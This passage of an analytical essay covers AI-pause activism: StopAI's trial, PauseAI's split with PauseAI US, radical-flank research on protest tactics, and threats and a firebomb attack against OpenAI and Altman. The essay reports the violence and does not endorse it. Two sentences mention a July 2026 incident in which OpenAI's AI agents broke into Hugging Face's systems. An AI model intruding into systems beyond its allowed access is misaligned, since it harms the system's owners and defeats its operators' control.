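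StopAI had also wanted publicity. The trial brought little at first: Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend StopAI's press conference on the opening day. Jail attracted more interest. The American news programme Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* broadcast a statement from Kaufmyn in jail and said that she was believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against the development of AI. (Police had earlier booked Reichstadter for allegedly breaching an order to stay away from OpenAI, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*, so "first" may be true only of a sentence.)

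By the time she was sentenced, StopAI was shifting its focus from AI companies to San Francisco's City Hall. Kaufmyn explained that legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". PauseAI had been making much the same argument since 2023.

### The break with PauseAI US

In her statement from jail, Kaufmyn said that the heads of technology companies knew they were putting humanity at risk and did it anyway because "they don't care about us". PauseAI objects to this kind of language as well as to locking doors. Around the start of September 2026, Fournes emailed PauseAI's supporters to say that the organisation "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". Fournes argued that campaigners should criticise harmful actions but never people's character, because attacks on character were incompatible with PauseAI's "fundamental commitment to nonviolence" and the movement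 would not win by vilifying people it was trying to persuade to negotiate.

Elmore had defended her approach in writing, arguing that AI is an emergency and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore. She also argued that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that calling people out brings in donations and recruits. In a post on X, she wrote that it was wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity. PauseAI US says on its fundraising page that most of its impact will probably come from moving the Overton window.

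A LessWrong commenter pointed out that none of Elmore's four reasons shows that harsh personal criticism moves the Overton window. The commenter acknowledged that Elmore knew far more about animal advocacy, but doubted that abrasive moral condemnation had worked well there. The cage campaigns Elmore cited in 2023 give her argument little support, because an AI company employee she calls a bad person can resign but has little to gain from any smaller concession.

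There are anecdotes on both sides. Someone who had interviewed Elmore said that her example made it easier for others to speak bluntly, though they thought she sometimes judged people without enough explanation. A British reader said they had hesitated to join PauseAI's UK chapter because they assumed PauseAI endorsed her hostility, and that quite a few others had told them something similar.

Yudkowsky supported the separation and rejected the complaint that it was petty infighting. He said that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic" to cut ties with PauseAI US, and would probably change his organisation's name to do it. When another commenter asked whether he agreed with PauseAI's reasons, he said he wasn't endorsing every paragraph.

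That commenter's objection was a good one. People need to judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, so it is absurd to treat such judgements as violence. Many readers who disliked Elmore's conduct agreed. If Altman has broken promises, a campaigner should be able to say that he is untrustworthy. It would be odd to list the broken promises but refuse to draw that conclusion.

Some critics thought the real problem was inaccuracy. One person wrote that Elmore had compared them to a defender of slavery over a tweet they had meant as a joke. A reader replied that they too had taken the tweet at face value. Another commenter concluded that Elmore had misjudged the person's character, and that PauseAI should require criticism to be accurate rather than forbid criticism of character. But requiring accuracy might not have prevented the insult, since Elmore seems to have believed what she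 said. A rule against attacking character would have prevented it, but would also have ruled out some attacks that were deserved.

Accuracy is also difficult because blame depends on what people know. The simplest argument for condemning AI developers is that they are bad people because they are helping to build something likely to kill everyone. One commenter pointed out that this follows only if they know what they are doing is wrong. Some may sincerely disagree about the risk, and others may be deceiving themselves, which the commenter also thought was wrong. Kaufmyn claimed to know which of these is true of company heads, but it is much harder to know for thousands of employees.

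Another suggestion was that organisations should report what people did and leave individuals to judge them. PauseAI could say that Anthropic had weakened a safety commitment, for example, and a member could add that she didn't trust its chief executive. This avoids turning one person's opinion into a party line that thousands repeat. It is a better rule than PauseAI's because it limits what the organisation says without requiring anyone to call criticism violent. It wouldn't have settled the dispute with Elmore, though, because she leads an organisation and, according to another commenter, regards her personal attacks as representing its views.

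### "Nuremberg trials"

The most heated argument was over Elmore's call for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company employees, including those who work on safety. In a blog post, she imagined that a disaster had frightened the world into a Pause and asked what should happen to those responsible. She expected them to say that building superintelligence hadn't been a crime at the time, and replied that defendants at Nuremberg had said the same.

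One critic thought this went beyond criticism and amounted to a call for state violence. Safety researchers inside companies can write papers that PauseAI shows to politicians as evidence for a halt, but the critic also thought they would be less likely to help people who plan to put them on trial. Others pointed out that the US Constitution forbids punishing people under laws passed after the act, and that the original trials ended in executions.

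A defender of the idea answered that civilised societies hold trials instead of resorting to violence. The defender wanted courts to apply existing offences, such as reckless endangerment, and thought that OpenAI should already face criminal charges over the July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This position is reasonable but isn't quite Elmore's, because she dismissed the absence of a law as an excuse in her post. The defender eventually agreed that "Nuremberg" was a poor word for explaining the idea from scratch, and would instead have called for prosecution under existing laws and for new laws against building dangerous AI.

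Even that version has a tactical problem, because employees who expect prosecution after a Pause have a personal reason to prevent one. Another commenter, citing Sun Tzu and the strategist Thomas Schelling, warned against leaving opponents no way to retreat. The commenter thought it would be better to let almost everyone off for what they had done so far and to enforce new laws strictly. This seems the more useful offer for a movement that wants AI company staff to resign or speak out.

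Some readers were more puzzled by PauseAI's talk of bringing people to the table. One argued that AI executives deserve no more say over the future than anyone else, and asked why a popular movement would want to negotiate with their companies. Another guessed that PauseAI hadn't meant people like Altman, but *Respectful dialogue* lists industry among the groups PauseAI wants at the table. Elmore wants the public to see AI development as shameful, while PauseAI hopes some developers will help end it, and those aims call for different language.

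### Funders

One commenter suspected that money had influenced PauseAI's decision. According to the commenter, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety work, had refused to fund PauseAI because the fund would not pay for advocacy or for anything resembling "calls for violence". The commenter said the fund defined such calls broadly enough to include jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. The commenter believed PauseAI had become so anxious about offending donors and their political allies that it began to describe ordinary criticism as violence. Another reader thought it sensible to leave a partner that big funders disliked, since campaigns for a Pause already struggle to raise money.

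PauseAI was short of money. A comment on the EA Forum post *One year of PauseAI UK* quoted the British chapter's warning that it had no funds beyond the end of June 2026. The timing fits the commenter's suspicion, but a donor that refuses to fund any advocacy wouldn't change its mind because PauseAI had dropped Elmore. PauseAI also says it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help its cause, and it may believe this even if it also needs the money.

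One commenter suggested that a funder could offer Elmore a deal in which she would give the PauseAI US name to PauseAI, start a new group with a more polemical name, and agree to be "like 10% more cautious" about criticising people.

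## What disruption does to the wider cause: studies and events

PauseAI keeps away from StopAI partly because outsiders confuse the two groups. Elmore's 2023 essay relied on nearly the opposite idea, that companies and politicians find moderates easier to deal with when somebody more alarming is around. Both are about radical flank effects, a term the sociologist Herbert Haines coined in 1984. The effect is positive if a movement's radical wing increases support for its moderates, and negative if it reduces that support.

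The usual explanation for a positive effect is contrast. People with placards look reasonable next to people who smash windows, so observers who think of themselves as reasonable identify with the placard holders. Radicals might also create a crisis that the authorities settle by making concessions to the moderates. A negative effect works by association, as observers who dislike the radicals assume that the moderates are much the same.

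Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money after Black Power and the urban riots of the 1960s, but this evidence comes from a single, successful movement. The sociologist William Gamson studied a random sample of 53 American campaigns from 1800 to 1945 and found that the presence of militant groups did not make less militant groups with the same interests more likely to succeed.

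### Experiments with invented protesters

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated radical tactics from radical aims in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, each person read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. The group either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches. The second experiment used the same design with climate groups, and its radical tactics were damaging property and throwing stones at the cars of fossil fuel workers.

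In both experiments, support for the moderate group rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation when the other group used radical tactics, which is a small effect. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Participants also rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical after reading about the radical group's, as the contrast explanation predicts.

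One group's radical aims did almost nothing to increase support for the more modest group. This counts somewhat against Elmore's argument that a loud demand for a Pause makes licensing look like a compromise. It doesn't refute her, because she was writing about which laws seem reasonable and this result concerns support for a group. If the same is true of AI, StopAI's call for a permanent ban does little to increase support for PauseAI, though its tactic of locking doors might help.

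Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that reading about the two groups in quick succession made participants more likely to contrast them. Outside an experiment, someone might hear about a blockade in spring, meet a PauseAI volunteer in autumn and not remember which group did what. The experiments also had no hostile politician or journalist trying to convince people that the two groups were the same.

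Two of the three researchers had already studied how radicals affect their own side. For *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump campaigns. In all six, people supported a movement less when it blocked highways, vandalised property or did something similar. In five, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their previous views. They thought the actions immoral and felt less connected to the people doing them. A LessWrong commenter cited the study while criticising activists. However, the researchers defined extreme protest as harmful or highly disruptive, which describes StopAI's blockades much better than PauseAI's marches.

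A blockade could therefore hurt the people who carry it out and still help another group in the same movement. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on this. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers told a representative sample of 8,001 French people about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. A more moderate climate group did not benefit. This experiment is much larger than Simpson's, and the office occupation is closer to StopAI's tactics than the use of entrails in Simpson's experiment.

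*They're going too far* reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults that may explain some of the disagreement. In the experiment, a radical flank raised support for moderates only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals instead of endorsing them. If the same is true of AI groups, StopAI can help PauseAI only while PauseAI keeps criticising it.

Whether disruption damages the wider cause is just as uncertain. In Germany, Philippe Joly of the Free University of Berlin found that people disliked mass obstruction but supported climate activists' goals about as much as before. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) described similar results from 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Blockading and spray-painting property lowered their opinion of the activists but not of climate action.

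Most of these experiments used short descriptions of protests. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt instead showed each of 2,573 people one of 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests, while another 649 people read none. Average support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from 47%, but the share of people who called themselves environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%. Readers were also more likely to name the environment as one of the country's main problems. The results are preliminary, and each person read only one article, but the articles included whatever hostility the newspapers had added. The results suggest that people can become more supportive of a policy while identifying less with the people who campaign for it.

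### A week on the M25

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied a real campaign in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. For a week in November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth.

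The UN's COP27 climate summit took place at the same time, which could explain the general rise. The researchers replied that a summit should have increased support for climate policy among people who noticed the protests, but they found no such link. That reply is sensible, but it also weakens the case for disruption. If anything, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil supported climate policies slightly less, though the difference could easily be chance. Friends of the Earth may have gained supporters without increasing support for its policies. A campaign for a Pause needs a law, so a better reputation for PauseAI would only be a step towards its goal.

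Social Change Lab's founder had worked with Extinction Rebellion, but the researchers registered their analysis plan beforehand, which limits how much their sympathies could affect the result. They also warned that the first survey might have increased the contrast by asking about both groups together.

### Violence beside a peaceful campaign

In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the 48 campaigns with an armed group operating in the same country, 22 (46%) succeeded, compared with 35 of the 58 (60%) without one. A gap this large would turn up about one time in seven even if armed groups made no difference. The success rate was lowest, at 41%, when the violence came from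 within the movement, but that difference was no longer reliable once the researchers allowed for other factors.

Chenoweth and Schock found a clearer difference in participation. After they adjusted for population, campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 people at their peak, against about 100,000 for the others, and larger campaigns succeeded more often. Violence may frighten people away, or campaigns that fail to attract people may be more likely to produce violence. They couldn't tell which from these figures, and they called their statistical results only suggestive, because the sample was small.

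Sit-ins and civil disobedience count as nonviolent in their data, so the study is not evidence against chaining a door. It does give activists reason to doubt that a violent fringe would help them. Chamberlain and Madsen reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 review, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. They found that radicals can either help or harm moderates, and that harm was more likely when the radicals were violent.

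### From climate to AI

Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI protest. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab's director wrote that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance, and proposed testing which dangers would make people sign a petition or join a campaign. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* reported Social Change Lab's finding that AI-enabled warfare worries people most and is therefore the most likely subject of protest. That finding might help PauseAI choose its message, but it isn't evidence about the effects of a StopAI blockade.

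In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) looked at six historical cases of protest against a technology and estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to the chance of each outcome. His estimates were 30 to 50 points for Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, but only 5 to 15 for Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons. He spent two to four hours on each case and disclosed that he had joined AI protests himself, so these are informed guesses from someone sympathetic to protest. He also counted public advocacy as protest, so the effect of disruption can't be separated from his estimates.

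A reader objected that companies in these cases were not prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that politicians did not see the technologies as vital to national competitiveness. *Go Mobilize*, Harrison's study of the crop protests, defended the comparison partly because those protesters had also faced powerful corporations. But a European government could refuse modified maize without fearing that China would get it first.

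The climate results also depend on people knowing the groups involved. After the M25 campaign, 92% of those surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was already well known. Social Change Lab warned that the benefit to moderates might be greatest in large movements, where people can easily tell the factions apart. PauseAI and StopAI have similar names and overlapping histories, and few people have heard of either. A protest that locks a door at OpenAI can't make PauseAI look moderate to someone who has never heard of PauseAI, and it may be the first thing that person learns about people who worry about AI.

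There are also reasons to expect a milder reaction. StopAI blocks the offices of AI companies, not commuters. Social Change Lab had found no harm to support for climate policy after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots earlier in 2022, and guessed that this was because the action caused the public less trouble. An unfamiliar cause also has more to gain from publicity. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cited Insulate Britain. Its roadblocks were unpopular, but she credited them with making home insulation a prominent issue, on which more moderate groups then won policy changes.

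Common Dreams reported on a survey of 120 academics in which nearly seven in ten thought disruptive tactics were at least quite important to a movement's success, particularly if its demands already had wide support. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, so a campaign for slower development might meet that condition, but StopAI is asking for a permanent ban.

Elmore's own example came from animal advocacy, where the evidence is mixed. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests can turn people against the cause in the short term, though other research by the group suggested that the backlash fades. None of these studies tests her claim that food companies settle with moderates to avoid radicals, because surveys of the public can't show how executives respond to pressure.

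### The threats against OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, StopAI's co-founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". During an internal dispute, Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of StopAI's leaders, and reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing. StopAI and PauseAI condemned violence after the lockdown. StopAI later said that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter from the group in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements".

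On 10 April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member of the organization.

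He had also joined StopAI's online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. StopAI says it firmly told him yes, and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it evidently couldn't help StopAI learn what he did after he left.

Elmore was travelling to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when people began asking her about the attack. She told Goldman that the Discord server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, that the suspect had never held a role in the organisation, and that it vets its volunteers. She felt that people were smearing PauseAI US. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it would "give people something other than violence to do". PauseAI gives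 a similar reason for existing. This is plausible, but the suspect had found both groups before allegedly attacking Altman's home.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic and has long followed both groups, blamed their message. She agreed that Elmore had never advocated violence, but argued that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radicalised when prominent figures keep telling them that extinction is imminent. She said the lockdown in November had been a warning. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that people too easily confuse groups that want to regulate or pause a technology with those that want to destroy it by force. He argued that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery, and that dismissing today's campaigners could feed the same resentment.

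Both could be right, since frightening people and then ignoring them sounds worse than doing either alone. Two cases are not enough to show what part rhetoric played. Weiss-Blatt's charge would also apply to the AI researchers and company heads who have warned of extinction, so it isn't really about protest. If the danger is real, people have to be able to talk about it. But campaigners can control whether they suggest that individuals must stop it themselves. StopAI came close to suggesting this in 2024, when it claimed that a small group could "very easily" halt AI by blocking doors.

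Campaigners who oppose violence have practical reasons as well as principled ones. Elmore described her work in Washington as "democratic change through democratic means". Governments would have to agree on a Pause and enforce it. An attack on one executive does not stop his competitors, and it gives the authorities an excuse to treat peaceful campaigners as a threat. StopAI hopes to earn sympathy when the police arrest someone like Kaufmyn for sitting in a doorway. It would lose that sympathy after an attack, because people are quicker to excuse harsh treatment of a movement they think is violent.

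The attack doesn't seem to have made the public less worried about AI, since almost the same share of Americans told pollsters in February and October 2026 that it was moving too fast. Neither poll measured opinions of PauseAI or StopAI, so the groups' reputations may have suffered without these polls showing it.

### Turnout in autumn 2026

The television station KTVU reported about two dozen people at a rally in San Francisco on 17 September 2026. PauseAI's rally on 21 November drew around 1,000, more than three times as many as joined its London march in February. On 5 December, hundreds joined a London march that other groups organised.

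The November figure suggests that the attack on Altman's home did not stop PauseAI from attracting people. It doesn't show that lawful protest recruits better than disruption, because the events differed in place, organisers and publicity. Some people may also have come because of the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Among the campaigns Chenoweth and Schock studied, those with more participants succeeded more often, but even campaigns with armed flanks averaged about fifty times as many people as PauseAI's rally.

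A head count also can't show whether a protest changed the minds of people who weren't there, or whether those who came wanted a Pause or had other complaints about AI. Nobody can count the people who stayed home because they had read about a firebomb.
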